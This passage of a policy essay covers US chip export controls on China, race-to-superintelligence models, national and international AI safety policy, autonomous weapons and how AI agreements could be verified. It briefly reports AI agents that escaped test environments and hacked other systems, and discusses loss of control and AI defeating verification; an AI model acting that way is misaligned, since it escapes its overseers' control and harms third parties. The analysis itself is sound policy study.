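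By then Beijing was less willing to let Chinese companies buy American chips. It discouraged companies from using the H20 and has effectively blocked imports of the H200 to encourage them to use Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

### The November 2026 rule and the Shenzhen summit

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule did not expressly cover a data centre in, say, Malaysia that sold computing time to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

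In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against such arrangements. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. Most shipments to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries also need licences, and the rule formally cancels the diffusion rule.

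China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). China could retaliate strongly by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, one day after the American restrictions on memory, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, less than two weeks after Washington had extended its blacklist to companies majority-owned by firms already on it. The two governments then agreed a truce in which Washington would hold off new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals (The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*). The timing makes it very likely that these Chinese measures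 were responses to American ones, and they led Washington to suspend the extension of its blacklist.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November without announcing any agreement on chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that their truce expires on 10 January 2027. After the summit, China extended the suspension of its controls on gallium and similar materials, but for only two months, compared with a year previously. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying compute to China, and six other firms in the region.

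It is unclear how strictly the United States will enforce the rental rule. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points to an exemption for systems that recommend content, which could become a large loophole because ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, appears to be the biggest customer of two major Malaysian sites. Trump also successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of the controls, who had resigned as chief executive during a scandal over chips reaching China.

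### Chinese chips, rented chips and smuggled chips

China makes few advanced AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of such chips, produces less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. Memory is one bottleneck. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a type of memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

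The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has compute equal to about 4.6 million H100s. Hindustan Times reports that the institute estimates China rents nearly a quarter of this compute and gets another fifth through smuggling. If so, more than two fifths of China's compute depends on routes that the United States is now trying to close. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of China's total compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because they are more often in large clusters.

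Trade records give some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz considers smuggling a plausible explanation for the gap (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*), although customs records can disagree for other reasons. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces other routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

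Estimates of US compute range from about six to sixteen times China's. The higher estimate is for compute used in training. The lower one, from Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), compares all compute installed in the United States with all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

Without the controls, China would almost certainly have more compute. Rhodium cannot observe what would have happened without them, but Chinese companies' behaviour supports this conclusion. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and that Washington returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have provided roughly as much compute as China's entire rented supply. Tencent's president has also told analysts that the new restrictions will slow the training of its models,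 which a company has little reason to admit to investors unless it is true.

### A six-month lag

Across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This gap is much smaller than the difference in compute might suggest. If American companies' training compute quadruples each year, a sixteenfold advantage equals two years of growth.

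One reason is that Chinese companies have the easier task of following, since they can use methods that American companies have already shown to work. They can also train their models on the answers of American models, which is called distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies in these ways. Good Chinese researchers also use each chip more efficiently. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised investors with a model that rivalled the best American ones and that it said had cost only about $6 million to train.

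The lag is also a poor measure of how many people can use a model. A company can copy an idea with few chips, but needs many to serve millions of customers or run thousands of AI researchers at once.

The new rule could widen the gap. ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10% of China's rented compute the rule blocks, China's frontier compute would be delayed by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so blocking half would delay it by five or six months. The models themselves would probably be delayed less, since Chinese companies could still learn from American ones.

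### Do the controls make China self-sufficient?

Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that such controls speed up the development of China's own chip industry, and that selling chips would keep China dependent on the United States. Rhodium estimated the American compute advantage under a looser policy, in which China rents compute through American cloud companies, and a stricter one, in which the United States stops smuggling and most foreign rentals and withdraws its permission to sell H200s.

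| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in every column. But if Huang is right, and Chinese production grows slowly under the looser policy but quickly under the stricter one, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would have given the United States a larger lead for a few years, after which it would have lost most of its ability to restrict China's supply.

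The order of events counts against the strongest version of this argument. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and in 2015 adopted an industrial plan with targets for domestic chips, long before the US controls. China's reluctance to accept the H200 also suggests that it will pursue self-sufficiency even when the United States is willing to sell.

The controls on chips probably helped Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers. Private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent preferred Nvidia chips when they could get them, but Alibaba now expects to train its models increasingly on its own hardware. The controls on chipmaking equipment, however, make it harder for Chinese factories to meet this demand. Selling China chips but not the machines to make them might have kept it dependent on US chips for longer, though it would have given China more compute in the meantime.

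### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Many researchers worry that companies could lose control of AI systems much more capable than people, or that criminals and governments could use such systems to make biological weapons. Reducing these dangers takes time, and a company that pauses may fall behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead so that it could "cash in" part of it when safety work required a delay. He hoped Washington could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

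Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), arguing that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was also calling for slower AI development in the United States so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later he said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called this delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about a fifth of a six-and-a-half-month lead.

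A delay may set the United States back less than that suggests, because if American companies hold back new models, Chinese companies have fewer to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead, even without an agreement with China. This weakens both the argument that safety is impossible without strict controls and the argument that the United States cannot risk slowing down at all.

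Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips and Nvidia benefits if it can sell them more. Beijing has noticed that Americans who want to slow AI often want to restrict China too. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that calls for restraint are a coordinated attempt to stop China from catching up. That suspicion would make it harder to negotiate the safety rules that Aschenbrenner wanted.

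A leader also might not use its lead to improve safety. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example prompts other companies not only to adopt better safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

### A model of safety and speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability c from 0 to μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

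A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity. When e is at its maximum of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead over the second team, and s cannot exceed 1. If the leader chose more safety than this, the second team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. That would be worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win, which is true whenever s is greater than Δ / e.

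When e is 1, the risk of disaster is 80 per cent with a lead of 0.2 and 40 per cent with a lead of 0.6. When e is 0.5, a lead of 0.2 leaves a 60 per cent risk.

Risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The next table gives the average risk when enmity is 1 and every capability up to the maximum, μ = 2, is equally likely.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
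| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the best two are usually closer together: their average gap is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Knowledge raises the risk in this example because a team that knows it is close behind has a strong reason to take risks, and the leader has to respond. In other settings, knowledge can lower the risk. If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams face a 56 per cent risk when each knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent when both know everything.

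The model supports Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's point that a larger lead allows more safety, but it also supports their critics, because the controls may increase enmity. If the controls raised the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the risk would rise from 40 to 50 per cent.

Another difficulty is that a single team holds the lead in the model, whereas the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Each company's closest competitor is therefore usually another American company. Denying chips to China does not widen the gap between American companies, so it can allow more time for safety only if those companies slow down together, or if they mind losing to each other much less than losing to China.

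The model leaves out a lot. Its teams care only about who wins and choose their level of safety only once, whereas real companies release AI systems repeatedly and can learn from smaller accidents. Like Richardson's equations, the model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for estimating the risk.

### Is racing self-defeating?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Advocates of racing assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps even the ability to disarm a nuclear rival. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and draw three conclusions from it.

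First, China would have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. The United States could avoid that danger only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. Second, an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Third, whoever controlled the AI would have enormous power at home, which could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

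They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each country's first choice is for both to hold back, but it will race if it expects the other to race. Suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If q is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so holding back is better only if q is above two thirds. If racing alone were worth 5 instead, each country would do better by racing no matter what the other did, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

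Even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the three dangers, rational governments could still race out of distrust. They propose verification to solve this, and expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, because private companies build the most advanced models, sell them to the public and use them to help build the next ones. Inspectors could count chips, but would find it much harder to tell which work was leading to superintelligence.

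The argument also depends on sudden progress. Katzke and Futerman accept that if capabilities improve gradually, rivals can keep up and nobody gains a decisive advantage. A six-month lag would then matter little militarily, which weakens both the case for racing and the reason to fear a pre-emptive attack. The lag could matter a great deal if AI systems soon begin to design their successors without human help. Rhodium judges that this is not yet possible but may be near.

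*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a partly different set of dangers: that the United States might lose the race, that the race might cause a war, and that humanity might lose control of AI. Its case for the danger of war is more tentative, because governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power. So far China has responded to the chip controls by restricting mineral exports, but it might respond differently if it thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

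Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Beijing's refusal of the H200 supports their doubt somewhat, because a government that put speed first would take every good chip it could get. But Chinese companies badly want those chips, and Beijing could also be preparing for a longer contest in which China no longer needs American suppliers. Rendall and colleagues treat earlier American decisions to loosen the controls as a sign that Washington was not consistently racing either, but the November 2026 rule makes that harder for China to believe.

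## US AI safety policy and international agreements on AI

AI safety policy limits what a country's own companies may build or release, whereas chip controls limit what China can build. Safety policy is therefore a form of unilateral restraint, like the US decision to give up biological weapons in 1969. The United States placed its first safety requirements on frontier AI companies in 2023, dropped them in January 2025 and accepted voluntary commitments instead in 2026. If other governments follow the United States, their rules should have tightened and loosened at similar times.

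### The Biden rules

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not stop anyone from building or releasing a model.

Two days later Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes the declaration's central claim, that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test new models.

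The United States also tried to set standards for military use of AI. In February 2023 it published a non-binding declaration on responsible use, which more than fifty countries eventually endorsed, though China and Russia did not. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The nuclear statement is the best example of a rival matching American restraint on AI. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to follow. China did so six months later, but Russia has not. China probably gave up little by making the promise, since nobody has shown that it wanted to let a computer launch its missiles. The same promise from Russia would mean more. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for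 automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

### The 2025 reversal

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. At the next major AI summit, in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. About sixty countries, including China, signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement said little about catastrophic risk, so the refusal mattered mainly as a signal.

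The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, described AI as a race that the United States had to win and called for removing rules that slowed companies down. It did keep some safety work, including government tests of frontier models for national security risks.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls the US approach a conscious decision not to regulate. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a federal AI regulator and to stop states from regulating AI development. In May Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of new models, saying "We're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version that asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release.

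### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and report the results to an independent committee of its board.

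The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, although IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line from the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. The companies have until 31 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so auditors will start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

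*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would tighten AI regulation: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None is law, and Trump could veto any of them, so foreign governments cannot yet count on a binding American policy.

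### What other governments did

| US action | China | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting order, 30 October 2023 | Signed the Bletchley declaration, 1 November 2023 | Agreed on its AI Act, 9 December 2023; in force 1 August 2024 | Hosted Bletchley; promised a law on the most powerful models, July 2024 |
| Order revoked, 20 January 2025; Paris refusal, 11 February | Signed the Paris statement; left a general AI law off its 2025 legislative plan | Signed the Paris statement; dropped a planned AI liability law, 11 February | Refused the Paris statement; renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, 14 February |
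| AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | Proposed a world AI organisation, 26 July; rules on labelling AI content from 1 September | Duties for makers of frontier models from 2 August; proposal to delay other AI rules, 19 November | Signed a technology pact with the United States, 18 September |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Discussed human control of military AI with Trump, 19 November | Reported to be planning investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, December | Did not back a call for binding rules on autonomous weapons, 22 October |

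Britain is the closest example of a state relaxing its AI policy after the United States did. It had started the AI safety summits and promised an AI law, but within a month of Trump's return to office it had refused to sign the Paris summit declaration and dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute. In February 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the promised bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. The government said it refused the declaration because the text was too vague on global governance and did not do enough about national security. Those objections may have been sincere, but they don't explain why ministers delayed the bill.

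The European case is more mixed. The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, long before Biden's order, so it was not copying Washington. It dropped the liability law on the day Vance spoke in Paris, which means it must have prepared the decision earlier. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had told the Commission in September 2024 that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies, and several large European companies later asked for a delay to the AI Act. American pressure may have helped these companies, but Europeans were already calling for lighter regulation.

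Europe also kept the rules that matter most for catastrophic risk. Since August 2025, companies have had to assess and reduce the dangers of their most capable models. Stricter duties generally start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the Commission gained powers to enforce the rules a year later. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission would soon investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

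Changes in China's AI policy have not followed changes in US policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that China has required security assessments before companies release generative AI since July 2023, three months before Biden's executive order. Much of that regime concerns political content, so it is weaker evidence that China was concerned about catastrophe. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also describe China backing away from stricter proposals in 2023 and 2024, while US policy was becoming stricter. They attribute this to fear of falling behind, and see members of the US Congress doing the same. Chinese officials seem to have reacted more to what American companies could build than to how the US regulated them.

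Some governments have tried to set up international institutions for AI. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. China has proposed a world AI organisation and offered to host it in Shanghai. Neither the UN bodies nor the Chinese proposal gives anyone power over a company training a dangerous model.

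European law comes much closer to replacing American rules, because American companies want European customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for advanced models in 2025, although Meta refused. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It used the same training threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations.

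The AI summits show that Washington's influence is easy to overstate. France decided to call its meeting an "Action" summit and put less emphasis on safety while Biden was still president. At India's "Impact" summit in February 2026, more than eighty countries, including the United States and China, supported a general, voluntary declaration. Host governments wanted investment and a share of the AI industry, and discussing catastrophic risks did little to attract them.

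Domestic motives therefore explain most of what China and the European Union have done, while American policy explains more of what Britain has done. If Biden's order had survived, Britain would probably have been more willing to introduce its AI bill, but European and Chinese rules would probably look much as they do now.

### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After their Beijing summit in May, China said the two had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments, except that the Americans call the technology "SI".

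A communication channel between the US and China could be useful even without any limits on AI. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, China might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation from the US could prevent retaliation. China would have to believe the explanation, however, and it might have doubts because a government that had ordered the attack would say much the same thing.

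At the November meeting in Shenzhen, the United States and China made a broader but vaguer promise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In its account, China said only that AI should stay under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

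The promise is also hard to interpret. If a commander approved an operation and software then chose hundreds of targets, a human would still have been "involved". Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

In September, Xi called for keeping AI "under human control", while Trump wanted to stay ahead and avoid slowing down, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. This contrast makes it harder to argue that Beijing is the main obstacle to talks. However, a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down, and Xi has not offered to limit Chinese models.

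### Autonomous weapons

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. A Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so the directive leaves the armed forces a lot of freedom.

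The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee votes on autonomous weapons every year, so its votes are an unusually clean test of whether other countries follow the United States. Almost none did when the United States changed its vote. It voted for the resolution in 2024, when 161 countries supported it, and against it in 2025, when 156 did. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

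Support for the texts of military AI summits, by contrast, has fallen. About sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed the text of the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the February 2026 summit in Spain, the United States and China declined to sign a similar text, and only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. These texts set out principles for a country's own armed forces, so governments may have been more reluctant to accept them without the strongest military powers than to vote for a UN resolution.

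Countries tried to start negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Fifty states, including France and Germany, had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft that year. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that the US largely preferred to let each state set its own controls under existing law.

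All 128 members of the convention have to agree, so one country can block a decision. An all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). On 21 November the conference instead gave experts two years to draw up an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate does not use the word "negotiate" because some delegations would not accept it (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

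The UN's disarmament chief called this agreement a significant achievement. Campaigners called it another two-year delay, and *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports their complaint that armed drones that can strike independently are already used in some conflicts. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts have to produce a text for the first time, but Russia and the United States can still reject it in 2028.

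A different American president would probably not have changed the result. Biden's administration also opposed a binding treaty, and Russia could have blocked one alone. China has said it supports a ban, but its 2022 proposal covered only weapons that meet all of several conditions, including being impossible to switch off. Very few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would hardly restrict China.

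The majority could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a ban did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Each treaty gained more than 100 members without the United States, Russia or China. But Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which shows how hard it is to keep a ban that a dangerous neighbour has not joined.

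### What an agreement on frontier AI would have to verify

Suppose governments agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size, or release one before it had passed certain tests. Baker and colleagues break the job of checking this into four parts:

- Companies trained and used their declared models in the way they say.
- Those models really pass the required tests.
- Known data centres are not doing other, undeclared work.
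- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips.

Inspectors could check a company's declared work by repeating some of it. The company would save records at intervals during training, and inspectors would pick a stretch at random, rerun it on computers that both sides had secured, and compare the results. They could also use power meters to check that the company had declared all its work. If the declared work should use 60 per cent of a site's computing capacity but the meter readings implied 90 per cent, a third of the computing would be unexplained.

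*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could also visit randomly chosen racks of chips to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. If someone had tampered with 1 per cent of the racks at a large site, checking 300 would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Sampling would expose far fewer trade secrets than a full search.

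Hidden chips are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that detection would be the first part to fail as the computing power needed for a violation falls. It uses figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has found the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public information, so most of the other chips are not hidden, but an inspectorate would still have to find them.

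Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s would take almost ten months to reach Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about a month to reach the European one. Someone cheating on an agreement could therefore train a fairly large model at a site near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

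Better algorithms would make this easier. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every eight months, then after two years the same violation would take only 1,250 chips running for ten months, and the building that housed them could pass for an ordinary warehouse.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. So few companies make advanced chips that inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a registered site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, and that factories could stop production if tracking failed. Tracking would not account for the millions of chips already sold, so the sooner an agreement is signed, the fewer untracked chips inspectors would have to find. As China's chip industry grows, tracking will depend more on access to Chinese factories.

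*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that many hardware mechanisms exist as concepts or early designs, but few are available now. Baker and colleagues think that security features in chips and devices attached to them can be bypassed until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for almost two decades after its expansion before a defector exposed it.

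*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that verification would work against a very capable AI that was trying to defeat it. Even perfect inspections would show only that a company had followed the rules, and governments would still have to choose rules that made AI safer.

The arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence for verification, even though these methods were imperfect. Satellite images can show missile silos but not what a data centre is computing, so an early AI agreement might have to cover only very large training runs, where violations are easiest to notice.

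### Would American restraint be exploited or matched?

Opponents of unilateral safety rules argue that each month American companies spend on tests gives China a month to catch up. Bessent said in November that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were already using. Without verification, China could also promise restraint but continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

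Those who expect restraint to spread reply that China has its own reasons for caution, since a government that wants control over its society has much to lose from AI that nobody controls. China already regulates its companies, and it matched the US promise on nuclear launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, want the United States to improve safety both on its own and with others. Ferguson wants to move quickly to AI arms control, modelled on the limits that followed the nuclear crises of the early 1960s. Greminger would start with shared definitions of extreme risks and minimum safeguards, which would require less of each side.

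Neither side has much direct evidence, because the United States has never given up anything important in AI. Biden's order required reports but no delays, so China's failure to respond with comparable rules is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real sacrifice.

American restraint could also reduce risk without being matched. Suppose each country's AI has its own independent chance of causing a global disaster:

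| | US risk | Chinese risk | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improves safety | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Only the United States does | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| China matches it | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| China cuts corners to get ahead | 5% | 15% | 19.25% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, China would have to become almost five percentage points more dangerous than before to cancel the benefit of US safety measures. Merely failing to copy the United States would not count as exploiting it. Missile restraint is different because it mainly protects the rival, whereas an AI company's safety measures also protect its own country.

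The calculation leaves out what each country would do with the power that advanced AI might bring, which is the main worry of people who want the United States to win. It also assumes that the two risks are similar. If China's were 50 per cent, halving the American risk would lower the total only from 55 to 52.5 per cent. American restraint therefore achieves less alone, and an agreement becomes more valuable, when China's safety is worse. Baker and colleagues make a related point that one careless developer may be enough to release AI that could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction.

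### Limits proposed by AI companies

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. Companies could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026), the suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

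Measuring perplexity takes little compute and gives a single number, like a count of warheads. But four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could stop improving its model's predictions and still make the model more capable through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Arms treaties have had the same problem. When the first US-Soviet agreement limited missile launchers in 1972, both countries put more warheads on each missile.

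Kaplan nevertheless offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. An agreement among American companies would remove some of the pressure they put on one another. But if Chinese companies did not join and kept up their present pace, they would reach the same limit about six months later, and the American companies would then have to decide whether to keep the limit.

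## How much policy shifts change the risk of a global catastrophe

In November 2016, soon after Donald Trump first won the presidency, the policy researcher Haydn Belfield argued in *President Trump as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that Trump would make a global catastrophe more likely, but did not say by how much. Ten years later, we can check many of the paper's predictions, but nobody has measured how much a president changes the risk. The high end of one leading estimate of the risk from war is forty times the low end.

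### Belfield's argument

Belfield attributed the relative peace since 1945 to trade, security alliances and liberal democratic values, all backed by American military power. He thought Trump was perhaps less committed to all three than any other president of the period.

Belfield's argument depends heavily on US unpredictability. When the leading state behaves predictably, other governments can trust its promises. They can also trust one another more, because they expect Washington to pressure anyone who breaks a deal. If they no longer know what Washington will do, they make fewer commitments and rely more on their own defences. The harm can therefore begin before the United States abandons any commitment. During the campaign, Trump had questioned whether he would defend a NATO ally, and Belfield thought this doubt was dangerous even if Trump never acted on it.

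Belfield expected the resulting tension to worsen four risks. Nuclear crises would become more likely, and more countries might want nuclear weapons. Governments would cooperate less on climate change and on detecting disease outbreaks. They might also race to develop new technologies instead of making them safe.

Belfield also worried about Trump's temperament, because a US president can order a nuclear attack with almost no checks. He doubted that Trump would show the restraint John F. Kennedy showed in the Cuban missile crisis if a similar crisis arose. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes an account of the 1962 crisis in which the hawks backed whatever seemed most likely to remove the Soviet missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves tried to minimise that risk.

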